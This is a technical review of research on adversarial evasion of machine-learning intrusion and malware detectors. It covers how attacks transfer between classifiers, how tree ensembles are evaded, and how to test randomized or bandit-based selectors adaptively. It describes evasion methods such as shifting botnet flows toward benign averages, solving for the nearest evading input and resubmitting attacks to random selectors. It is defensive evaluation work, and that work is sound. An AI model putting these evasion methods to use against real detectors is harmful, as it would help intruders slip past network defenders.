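Attacks built against one kind of classifier often fool others, but the success rate depends heavily on which classifier the attack targeted and which one classifies the input. These rates largely determine how much a defender can gain by selecting from a mixed pool.

### Why attacks transfer

Classifiers in one pool usually learn from the same data, and the accurate ones have to rely on much the same evidence. For instance, flows in a flooding attack tend to carry many packets in a short time. A random forest stores that pattern as thresholds and a neural network as weights, but both will score a flow as more benign if it is less like a flood.

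Training classifiers on separate data may do little to stop an attack on one from fooling the others. In an example from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), two logistic regression models learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, each from different images. They ended up with similar weights, so similar changes to an image fool both.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put this into a formula. Suppose the attacker may move an input by a distance ε and chooses the direction that raises the surrogate's error fastest. For small changes, the target's error then grows by about

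ε · G · cos θ,

where G is the size of the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the gradients of the two classifiers. G reflects how sensitive the target is to changes in general. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the surrogate serves the attacker as well as the target itself would. At 60 degrees cos θ is 0.5, so the attacker needs a change about twice as large for the same effect. The attack gains nothing only at 90 degrees or more. Using different classifiers can therefore make evasion more expensive without preventing it.

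The surrogate's complexity also affects how well an attack transfers. Demontis and colleagues found that evasion attacks generally transferred better when they were built against simpler surrogates, whose training penalised large weights more heavily. A complex model's error surface can change a lot when the model is trained on a different sample of the same data, so an attack that relies on the details of that surface may fail against other classifiers.

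### The first broad measurements

Early studies of transfer nearly always involved a neural network. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended this work to five kinds of classifier that read handwritten digits. They first trained five copies of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Attacks on one logistic regression model fooled the other copies more than 94% of the time, and attacks on one neural network fooled the other networks at least 49% of the time. Attacks on support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers fooled other copies of the same kind less often.

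They then tested each attack on the other kinds of classifier. Examples built for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with success rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which classifier the attack was built for. A vote of all five classifiers mislabelled 44.14% of the examples built for logistic regression. The attack on the decision tree made much smaller changes to the images than the other attacks did, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs.

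Demontis and colleagues tested their explanation on classifiers that distinguish 8s from 9s. The attacker had no access to the target and trained surrogates on separate images. Attacks from simple surrogates worked about as well when the attacker had only a fifth of those images. Transferred attacks came closer to matching the success of direct attacks when the gradients of the surrogate and target were more closely aligned.

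They also attacked random forests. On digits, small changes built to fool most other models fooled the forests too. The forests held up much better on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features to an app and remove none. The researchers explain that an attack on an image changes almost every pixel, so it probably crosses a threshold in every tree, whereas changing a few features leaves most trees unaffected. A forest's resistance to transferred attacks therefore depends partly on what the attacker can change.

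### Fifteen intrusion detectors and one surrogate

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) is the widest recent comparison for network traffic. It used 6.3 million flows, 82% of them benign, from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several traffic collections. Alatawi ran eight attack methods against a neural network with two hidden layers, then tested that network and 14 other detectors on the altered flows. The attacks changed the scaled features directly, with no check that real traffic could have such values, so an intruder could probably make only some of these changes.

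Alatawi reports each detector's detection rate on a mixture of 230,879 ordinary malicious flows and 205,224 altered ones. A detector that catches a share d of the ordinary flows and m of the mixture therefore catches (m − 0.529d) / 0.471 of the altered ones. The last column below uses this formula and is accurate to about two percentage points.

| Detector | Ordinary malicious flows missed | Altered flows missed |
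|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as the surrogate | 8% | 82% |
| Random forest | 3% | 71% |
| Decision tree | 3% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 3% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 22% | 45% |
| Another neural network, with one hidden layer | 9% | 32% |
| LightGBM | 2% | 25% |

The same calculation gives an average of 56% across all 15 detectors. That matches one of the two averages in the paper, but the other, 41%, which appears in the abstract and conclusion, doesn't fit the table.

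Model family does not predict these results well. The results for the two neural networks differ far more than those for the surrogate and the random forest. XGBoost and LightGBM both build boosted trees, but XGBoost missed twice as many altered flows as LightGBM. LightGBM's scores imply false alarms on about 6% of benign flows, compared with 1% for XGBoost, which may account for some of the difference.

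Success rates also depended on the attack method. The fast gradient sign method, its iterative version (projected gradient descent) and DeepFool, which moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary, had median success rates between 82% and 88%. HopSkipJump averaged 53%.

Alatawi also combined nine of the detectors that did best on clean traffic. The altered flows evaded a majority vote 60% of the time, an average of the members' probabilities 55%, and a trained combining model 52%. A selector that used the nine equally often would have missed about 55%, the average of their individual miss rates. LightGBM alone missed 25%, but a bandit rewarded for accuracy on ordinary traffic would rarely choose it because of its false alarms.

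### A neural network against a forest

Other researchers have limited the attacker to changes that real traffic allows. Debicha (2023), in *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, designed such an attack for botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under one operator. The operator can change how long a connection lasts, how many packets it carries and how many bytes go each way. The attack works as follows:

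1. Listen to the network and calculate the average benign value of each of these features.
2. Move the malicious flow a little towards those averages, trying different combinations of the four features.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on them, such as bytes per second, and pull impossible values back into range.
4. Stop when the surrogate labels the flow benign. Otherwise, repeat with larger changes.

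Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, repeated this attack on CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, with a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest of 200 trees as the target. The forest's accuracy fell from 99% to 87%, and its detection rate for distributed denial-of-service traffic, in which many machines flood one victim, fell to zero.

They used the test to illustrate a "Transferability Feasibility Score", a weighted sum of three similarities between surrogate and target:

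score = α · features + β · architecture + γ · training data.

A high score means the attack relies on similarities that a real attacker could not count on, so it does not predict success. For this pair, the three parts of the score were 1.0, −0.61 and 0.61, and the total was 0.52.

The score has serious problems. One pair of models cannot establish the high correlation with attack success that the abstract reports, or determine three weights. The architecture part measures the distance between two lists of settings, but numbers of trees and neurons have no common unit. The surrogate used four features and the forest used those four plus two calculated from them, so by the paper's formula the feature overlap should be 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 1.0.

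Ennaji and colleagues conclude that transfer is less feasible against ensembles, yet their own target, an ensemble of 200 trees, missed every flood. The attack probably succeeded because it makes flows resemble average benign traffic, which any accurate detector has to let through, so it requires little knowledge of a particular model's boundary.

### Port scans and the direction of transfer

*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (North, Kaluskar and colleagues, 2026) tested on live traffic whether attacks built against one classifier fool others. In a port scan, an intruder sends probes to a machine to find out which services it runs. The detector ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and used either XGBoost, a plain neural network (MLP), or a 1D-CNN, a neural network that slides small filters along the list of features. The three models caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of the probes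 in an ordinary scan.

The attacker was a program that learned by trial and error. For each probe, it chose one of 1,250 combinations of delay, payload size and TCP flag, which marks a packet's purpose. It received a reward when the detector labelled the probe normal, with a deduction for slow probing. Depending on the test, it had access to none of the detector's 154 features, the 20 most important ones or all of them.

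North and colleagues then froze five of the learned policies and tried each on a detector it had not trained against.

| Policy learned against | Features visible | Tested on | Probes that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | none | 1D-CNN | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 20 | 1D-CNN | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | all | 1D-CNN | 96.8% |
| 1D-CNN | all | XGBoost | 65.0% |
| MLP | 20 | XGBoost | 0.4% |

The two tests with all features visible give the fairest comparison of directions. The policy trained against XGBoost evaded the 1D-CNN 96.8% of the time, while the policy trained against the 1D-CNN evaded XGBoost 65.0% of the time. In training, policies that learned against XGBoost with all features visible had evaded it only 76.9% of the time on average. The higher rate against the 1D-CNN suggests that the 1D-CNN was easier to fool.

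These numbers come from one training run per policy and 500 probes per test, so 0.4% means two probes. North and colleagues also used the same random seeds, the starting values for a program's random numbers, for all three targets. When the attacker saw no features, two of the three seeds produced the same sequence of actions against every detector. The 99.8% in the first row therefore reflects a largely shared sequence more than a policy specific to XGBoost. The runs with all features visible also overlapped, though less.

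In the transfer test, the policies that saw 20 features received the 20 most important to the new detector, and the lists for XGBoost and the 1D-CNN have only six features in common. The 0.4% may partly reflect a policy working with unfamiliar inputs, so it is weak evidence that XGBoost resists attacks built for an MLP.

Evasion also did not always produce a useful scan. The policies that saw features relied heavily on probes made of SYN-ACK packets, which normally answer a connection request. In the logs, these probes got the same reply whatever the state of the port, so an intruder would have learned nothing from them.

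### Do tree models resist because their gradients are zero?

Tree models give an attacker no gradient to follow, as *SHIELD-IDS* argued, but the decision boundary can still be close. Suppose a tree labels a flow benign if it lasts longer than 2 seconds. At 1.99 seconds the gradient is zero, yet an extra 0.02 seconds changes the label. Demontis and colleagues found a real example in one of their forests, where a tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's answer.

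An attacker who knows the trees can calculate the nearest evading input without any gradient. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Give each threshold test in the trees a variable that is 1 if the input passes and 0 if it fails.
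2. Give each leaf, the end point of a path through a tree, a variable that shows whether the input reaches it.
3. Add constraints that keep these variables consistent. An input below 3 must also be below 5, for example, and it must reach exactly one leaf in each tree.
4. Require the leaf values to add up to the wrong label.
5. Find the solution closest to the original input.

The problem is NP-complete in general, but a commercial solver handled the ordinary tree ensembles tested. On images of 2s and 6s, boosted trees and random forests misclassified at most 0.25% of clean images, but they were the easiest of seven models to evade under all four distance measures, easier even than the linear models.

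Decision-based attacks need no gradient either. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tried two of them, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, on detectors trained on CIC-IDS-2017. The table shows how often these and other attacks succeeded.

| Detector | Six gradient attacks | ZOO | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (MLP) | 97–99% | 2% | 65% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 6–98% | 3% | 4% | 40% |
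| Decision tree | do not apply | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | do not apply | 14% | 98% | 98% |
| XGBoost | do not apply | 22% | 88% | 98% |
| Trees and neural networks combined | do not apply | 50% | 97% | 97% |

ZOO mostly failed against the forest and XGBoost, as expected from the argument about gradients. The two decision-based attacks fooled every tree model at least 88% of the time and did better against them than against the neural network. ZOO's results against single trees are less consistent. It fooled the decision tree almost every time here, but in Paya and colleagues' tests the tree resisted it better than any other single classifier.

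An attacker can also compute gradients on a differentiable surrogate model and use them to craft attacks on tree-based classifiers. In Alatawi's tests, altered flows crafted using a neural network evaded the random forest 71% of the time. Having no gradient therefore gives trees some protection against attacks that try to measure it directly, but it is no reason to expect trees to catch attacks that evade the neural networks in a pool.

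### How to read a transfer table for a pool

The owner of a pool of classifiers can directly measure how often attacks on one fool the others by attacking each classifier and testing the altered inputs on the rest. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Attack built for | Against forest | Against neural network | Against logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 95% | 30% | 20% |
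| Neural network | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Logistic regression | 50% | 40% | 95% |

Each row is an attack the attacker could choose. If the selector uses the three classifiers equally often, an attack's overall success rate is the average of its row, which is 48% for the first attack, 73% for the second and 62% for the third. An attacker who knows the pool will therefore build the attack against the neural network. The six transfer rates average 45%, so judging the pool by that figure would make it look much safer than it is.

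The rates also depend on which of the two classifiers the attack was built against. Attacks on the neural network fool the forest 70% of the time, but attacks on the forest fool the network only 30% of the time, a difference that a single similarity score for the pair would not show.

When 99% of inputs go to the forest and the rest are split equally among the other classifiers, the attack built for the forest becomes the strongest, at about 94%.

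A table of pairs doesn't show whether the same inputs fool several classifiers at once, so it can't establish how well a majority vote would do. In the second row, the attack could fool a vote on anywhere from 60% to 100% of inputs. To find the actual figure, the owner has to record every classifier's result on every altered input.

The comparison is fair only if every attack starts from the same inputs and works under the same limits. It should also include the error rates on unaltered inputs. In Alatawi's tests, logistic regression missed 45% of altered flows, but it also missed 22% of unaltered malicious flows.

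### Attacks built on several models at once

Like MTDeep's table of attacks, a table built from single-model attacks leaves out attacks designed to fool several models at once. Those attacks usually transfer better because they have to exploit weaknesses the models share.

Averaging the gradients of several surrogates can help an attack transfer because the average points closer to the gradient of a new target. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. If θ is the angle between the attacker's gradient and the target's, cos θ is 0.50 with one surrogate. Averaging four surrogates shrinks their individual parts relative to the common part and raises cos θ to 0.63. With very many surrogates, it approaches 0.71.

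The attacker can also give some surrogates more weight than others. Zhang and colleagues found that weights adjusted by a search program to make the attack more successful worked better than equal weights. A transfer table for a pool should therefore include at least one row for an attack built on all its members together.

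## Does the protection survive an attacker who plans for the selector?

Random selection can stop an attack tool from finding adversarial examples without making those examples rarer. When different classifiers answer its queries, their responses mislead the search and the tool reports failure, even though an input that fools most of the pool may be close by.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscation. Obfuscated gradients give an attack no useful direction to follow, but the adversarial examples still exist and can still be found by searching in another way. A pool like Apollon's has both random draws and steps with no usable gradient, such as the thresholds in a decision tree, and either can cause obfuscation.

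"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all presented as secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed for those seven broke six completely and one partly.

### Averaging out the selector's choices

An attacker can average out the randomness by following the mean gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Against a selector, an attacker who has copies of the classifiers doesn't need to sample. A pool of five has only five possible draws, so the attacker can weight each classifier's gradient by its selection share and sum the results.

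An attacker who can only send queries can overcome the selector's noise, but has to repeat each query and average the scores. In the earlier ZOO example, with two classifiers whose errors differ by 0.1, a selector that uses both equally often gives the estimated slope a typical error of about 3.5. Sending each query 100 times cuts that to 0.35. This is slow because the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries.

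Repeating queries helps the attacker more quickly when the system returns only labels. In the earlier example of a ten-step binary search, sending each query five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of an error-free search from 35% to 92%, and the number of queries from 10 to 50.

Athalye and colleagues broke a defence that resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers had tested it against an attack on a small set of fixed patterns, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate. They dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the patterns and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the defence ten times out of ten. Another defence switched off parts of a neural network at random, and its designers had tested it with a single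 gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and also reduced its accuracy to zero.

### What an adaptive test has to include

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, with knowledge of everything except the outcome of the random draws. An adaptive attacker facing a bandit selector would therefore know the classifiers, the update rule and roughly how often each classifier is currently selected. Paya and colleagues did not test their defence against such an attacker.

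A test is flawed, and obfuscation may be the reason, if a single gradient step beats many small ones, if an attack without access to the gradient beats one that has it, or if an attacker who may change the input without limit still fails. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of the usual signs and still owe its results to obfuscation.

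In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though the designers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

Keeping the exact classifiers secret gives only partial protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) covers the case where the defender retrains the model with a different random seed and keeps the new version private. Attacks built on the public version were less effective against the private one but still worked. When the attacker trained several models and built examples to fool all of them, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. A test of a selector should therefore include an attacker who has trained a similar pool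 of classifiers.

### Why averaging is not always enough

Testing a random choice among classifiers with an attack that follows the average gradient can overstate its robustness. Suppose an attacker can change a flow by a total distance of 1.2. Moving it by 1 along one feature fools the first classifier, and moving it by 1 along another feature fools the second. If the selector uses both classifiers equally often, the average gradient points diagonally between the two features. A diagonal move of 1.2 changes each feature by only 0.85, so it fools neither classifier, and the test shows perfect robustness. Moving along either feature alone would have succeeded half of the time.

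Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this can happen and designed an attack called ARC that avoids it. ARC goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the selector uses most. For each classifier, it looks for a change to the input that would fool it, combines that change with the one found so far, and keeps the result only if the selector's expected accuracy does not rise.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* applies ARC to the two-network mixtures of Pinot and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, one such mixture was 61.1% accurate under the averaging attack, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC, the mixture's accuracy fell to 40.7%, below the single network's. The same reversal occurred with all five network designs and all four image collections that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried. Restarting the averaging attack from ten random points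 did not reveal this weakness. In this case, the best selection rule was to use the more robust network every time.

They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Examples built against one network fooled it completely but left each of the others about 87% accurate. These transfer rates imply that a selector that uses all three equally would keep about 58% accuracy against an attack on one network. The averaging attack reduced accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. Mixing still helped a little, because each network alone had about zero accuracy against its own attack. But most of the apparent protection came from testing with attacks that targeted only one network at a time.

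### Trying again

Some attackers need only one success. If the selector draws afresh each time and an adversarial example gets through with probability p, then the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The middle row describes an example that fools only one of five equally used classifiers. Against an attacker who keeps resubmitting it, such a selector is about as weak as its most easily fooled classifier. Resubmitting an unchanged input to a fixed classifier doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier gives the same answer every time.

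The p in this formula is the success rate of one particular example. An average success rate of 50% could mean that every example fools half of the pool, in which case five tries raise the rate to 97%. It could also mean that half of the examples fool every classifier and the rest fool none, in which case repeated tries don't raise the rate. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to submit each example many times.

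*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The paper demonstrates the weakness on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. It compares this defence with a version that reuses the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with the recommended 100 copies per image.

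Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness contributes little to robustness. Removing it made almost no difference to two of the three defences they studied. The third adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. It was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with only one. That loss of 21 percentage points is substantial, although Lucas and colleagues emphasise how much robustness remains without randomness. Some of the difference may be obfuscation, because they used the same standard attack as the defence's designers. All three defences add noise to the input rather than choosing among different classifiers, so only the arithmetic of repeated tries applies directly to a selector.

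The same arithmetic favours the defender when an intruder needs a series of flows to pass. With p = 0.5, the chance that five flows all get through is only 3%, whereas an example that reliably fools a fixed classifier would get all five through. Random selection therefore protects better against an intruder who has to stay unnoticed for a long time than against one who needs only one flow to pass.

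### How concentration helps the attacker

If a bandit sends about 99% of flows to the random forest, as in the earlier estimate, an attacker who can fool the forest will rarely need to try more than once.

Concentration also removes most of the noise that made probing difficult. The chance that ten queries in a row all go to the forest is about one in ten million when five classifiers are used equally, but about 90% when the forest receives 99% of queries. An attacker can then use a standard query attack without averaging, because the classifier is practically fixed.

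Concentration helps the defender in one respect. An attacker who can fool only naive Bayes would need about five tries on average if the selector used all five classifiers equally, but more than 100,000 if naive Bayes classified only seven flows in a million. A bandit that rarely uses weak classifiers therefore protects better than uniform selection against attackers who can fool only those classifiers, but it does so by relying more on the strongest classifier, which makes that classifier an easier target.

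*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in power grids, where attackers feed false measurements to the control system and learn from past measurements how to avoid detection. Detection rates fell as attackers collected more data, but they stayed substantially higher when the defender picked at random from a set of generated defences than when it always used the one with the highest estimated value.

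### Moving-target defences against malware

Rashid and Such carried out the broadest re-evaluation of defences that switch among models. They tested four moving-target defences: MTDeep, their own StratDef, and two systems that periodically generate new versions of their models, DeepMTD and Morphence. They used two collections of Android programs, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR.

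The transfer attack used a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine as surrogates, and kept only the examples that fooled at least three of them. The query attack copied features from harmless programs into malware until the detector passed it.

| Measure | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack, highest evasion rate against any defence | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
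| Query attack, average evasion rate across all defences | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Repeat evasion rate against StratDef, transfer attack | 95% | 53% | 65.4% |

These figures are for attackers with no access to the training data. The comparison includes voting systems and a single adversarially trained network, and several of the moving-target defences did no better than that network. Attacks on SLEIPNIR were less successful partly because the attacker could only add features to a program, whereas on the Android datasets the attacker could also remove some.

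*StratDef* (2022) describes a system that picks varied models, partly so that fewer attacks transfer between them, and chooses among them strategically when an input arrives. The paper reports better results than other defences even under the heaviest attack. The later tests support this only in part. The transfer attack evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, and the query attack evaded it only about 20% of the time on DREBIN. But the query attack succeeded much more often on AndroZoo, and attackers who knew which features were common in harmless programs often evaded StratDef.

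The repeat evasion rate is the share of 100 further attempts in which the same example gets through again. It was 100% for the other moving-target defences, so in practice they gave each example the same answer every time. StratDef's rate on SLEIPNIR was 53%, which shows that its switching often blocked repeat attempts. But if every example had that rate, an attacker who submitted the same one five times would get it through at least once 98% of the time.

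MTDeep's result on malware is an extreme case of concentration. Its game-theoretic calculation is meant to produce a mixture of models, but it assigned all inputs to one, which left no randomness and let attackers treat the system as a single classifier. A defence that optimises for robustness can therefore still concentrate if one model performs best against the attacks included in the calculation.

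Rashid and Such recommend against letting user activity alone determine when a defence changes. They inferred from repeated queries that Morphence replaced its models after about 1,000 requests, so an attacker could finish an attack before the change. Their warning applies to a bandit because its selection shares depend entirely on the traffic it receives and the feedback on that traffic.

The attackers in these tests did not know they faced a moving-target defence, although the mixed surrogates allowed for the possibility. An attacker who knew the selection rule could probably do better. The tests also changed lists of program features rather than building working malware, so some of the examples might be hard to produce in practice.

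### Has anyone tested a bandit selector this way?

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on a bandit that selects among intrusion detectors. The closest recent systems use selectors trained in advance. *DYNAMITE* (2025) trains an XGBoost model to choose a defence for each input, and *SAGE* (2025) also chooses defences per input. *SAGE* reports no known earlier work on dynamic defences for machine-learning intrusion detectors under adversarial attack, which overlooks Apollon. Results for either system would reveal little about a bandit's random draws, because an attacker can treat a deterministic trained selector and its classifiers as one large model.

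The evidence on bandit selection is therefore indirect. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success against any selector that makes a new draw each time, and ARC can be used against any random choice among classifiers with gradients. It remains unknown how much a well-designed attack would reduce Apollon's detection rates.

### Is it worth making attackers send more queries?

Defenders can answer that a breakable defence can still be useful. If random selection forces an attacker to send ten times as many queries, that may be enough for somebody to notice. Athalye and colleagues reject a related argument, that a defence is more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. But they are writing about computing time, which costs the attacker little and alerts nobody, whereas queries to a live detector can be expensive and can alert somebody. Lucas and colleagues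 accept this limit on their persistent attacker, who operates where queries are cheap and carry no risk.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose counting the two kinds of query separately:

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of being flagged.

A query is flagged when the detector labels it as bad, which may lead to a blocked account or an investigation. In tests on photographs, at least half of the queries in every standard decision-based attack were flagged. HopSkipJump typically needed 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. If a selector forced the attacker to repeat each query five times, nearly 4,800 queries would be flagged.

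Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks this way and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. But one version of HopSkipJump needed at least 350 times as many harmless queries, which is worthwhile only if the attacker would make around 1,000 harmless queries to avoid a single flagged one. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that these quieter attacks still trigger a few hundred alarms, more than enough to make a defender suspicious.

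Noise can work when queries are limited, but not against every attack. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed attackers 1,000 queries per image. Adding random noise to the images cut the success rate of one attack that estimates gradients from 83% to 12%, but an attack that replaces a few pixels succeeded 80% of the time without the noise and 83% with it. Averaging repeated answers helps attackers who have more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that attackers who did this with up to 10,000 queries per image beat noise on the input almost 80% of the time and noise on the output 70% of the time.

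Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that alters the confidence scores to point an attacker in the wrong direction. It uses no randomness, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30% of images, but both attacks came from earlier work and neither targeted this mechanism. The defence also leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it does not protect against attackers who use only labels.

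Systems that look for suspicious series of queries have a poor record. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked four systems that store past inputs and reject new ones that are too similar. The best of these had kept the success rate of standard attacks near 0%. When the researchers used the rejections to work out how different their queries needed to be, the success rate rose to almost 100%. This result matters less for a network where a rejection also prompts a human investigation, unless the attacker can easily switch to new accounts or machines.

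Probing a network is riskier for an attacker than probing a public image service. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) notes that frequent probes can easily trigger alerts, and describes attackers who avoid this by watching response times and packet delays. Such signals could undermine a selector in particular, because a forest of 100 trees and a logistic regression may take measurably different times to answer.

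An attacker with few queries can also use them more carefully. In *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021), the attacker uses Thompson sampling to choose whether each query improves a surrogate or tries an attack, learning which works better. At worst, this came close to the best fixed plan, in which the attacker trains the surrogate first and switches to attacking at the ideal moment. At best, it produced many successful examples that no such plan could.

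How much protection the extra queries provide therefore depends on where the attacker does the work. An attacker who learns by probing the live system must send it every repeated query. One who builds examples on a private pool sends only the finished ones, and the expected number of failures before the first success is (1 − p) / p, where p is the probability that an example fools the selected classifier. An example that fools half of the selector's choices raises one alarm on average before it succeeds. An example that fools a forest handling 99% of the traffic raises about 0.01.

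## What happens when the bandit's feedback is missing, late or manipulated?

A bandit can adapt only if it learns which of the classifiers' labels were wrong. In tests, the dataset supplies the true label of every flow, but a live system doesn't have these labels. A successful evasion is by definition an attack that nobody flagged.

### Where the rewards come from

True labels usually come from people, who can check only a small share of inputs. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that up to 10,000 new apps appear on the Google Play store each day and that an average company manually reviews about 80 a day, or 0.8% of that number. Their malware detector treats each app as a small bandit problem with three arms: call it benign, call it malware, or pass it to an analyst. They decided against existing neural bandit algorithms partly because those learn from complete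 histories, whereas a malware detector gets labels for only a few selected apps.

The owner of a classifier pool therefore has to decide how an unchecked flow should change a classifier's record. The simplest rule counts a decision as correct if no feedback arrives. Suppose the earlier classifier A, with 90 right and 10 wrong, lets through 100 altered flows, while B stays at 85 right and 15 wrong. With true labels, A's record would become 90 right and 110 wrong, and the bandit would switch to B. Under the simple rule, A's record becomes 190 right and 10 wrong, and B's chance of beating it falls from about 15% to under 1%. The bandit then selects A more often as a result of the attacker learning to evade it.

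Under this rule, only false alarms are recorded as mistakes, so a classifier that labelled everything benign would have a perfect record.

The owner could instead update the record only when an analyst has investigated an alarm, which rewards precision. In the first example, with 1,000 flows, 120 of 150 alarms were justified, or 80%. If attackers then got 60 of those 120 malicious flows past the detector, precision would fall to 60 in 90, or 67%. Evasion does change the record here, but precision would fall just as far if the attackers had never sent those 60 flows.

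### How long recovery takes

Even prompt and correct labels change a long record slowly. Suppose the random forest has 9,996 successes and 4 failures, and an attack then makes it miss every flow. The table shows how many consecutive recorded misses would bring its estimated success rate below each alternative's accuracy. The last two columns use the discounting rule described earlier, in which old results lose weight faster when c is larger.

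| Forest falls below | All results count equally | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (0.9980) | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Neural network (0.9766) | 235 | 24 | 3 |
| Logistic regression (0.9516) | 504 | 50 | 5 |

Without discounting, the bandit moves to the decision tree after 16 misses, but the tree is the classifier in the pool most similar to the forest. In Alatawi's tests, most of the altered flows evaded each of these two models. If an attack fools the forest, the tree and the neural network, the bandit has to record enough failures for each of them before logistic regression ranks first. With 10,000 earlier results for every classifier, that takes about 1,250 recorded misses. Running all the classifiers on each labelled flow would cut this to about 480, because the bandit would record failures for all three at once.

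Discounting speeds up recovery a hundredfold when c is 0.01, but a single ordinary error then puts the forest below the tree. The forest needs about 164 correct labels in a row to get back above it, and it can add to that run only when the selector picks it, which may rarely happen unless every classifier has a minimum share. Apollon's shares hardly changed under attack, so its tests cannot show how recovery with discounting works in practice.

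The table also assumes that every miss is recorded. Suppose instead that altered flows make up 1% of traffic, the forest misses all of them, and analysts check 80 random flows out of 10,000 a day. If only checked flows count, and all count equally, the forest's mean falls below 0.9980 after about 1,790 checks. That takes 22 days, during which some 2,200 altered flows get through. The mean would never fall below logistic regression's 0.9516, because the forest still labels 99% of the traffic correctly.

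Delay adds to the losses. If labels arrive a week late and the attacker sends 100 altered flows a day, 700 reach the detector before the system records the first failure. The system must also have stored which classifier handled each flow.

### What true labels did for malware detectors

The closest measurements of such a feedback loop come from retraining. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month until the end of 2024. Each month a simulated analyst supplied the true labels of 400 apps (roughly 9% of an average month's apps), usually those the detector was least sure about.

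The attacker knew each detector completely and added code from harmless apps to malware. The table gives the share of previously detected malware that then passed as benign.

| Detector | Altered apps kept out of retraining | Altered apps included | Attacker also tries to avoid review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 100% | 26% | 21% |
| DeepDrebin (a plain neural network) | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| Random forest | 100% | 80% | 73% |
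| LightGBM | 100% | 81% | 83% |
| Drebin (a linear model) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector was confident enough in its wrong answer that an analyst would probably not see the app. This helped the attacker against some detectors but not others.

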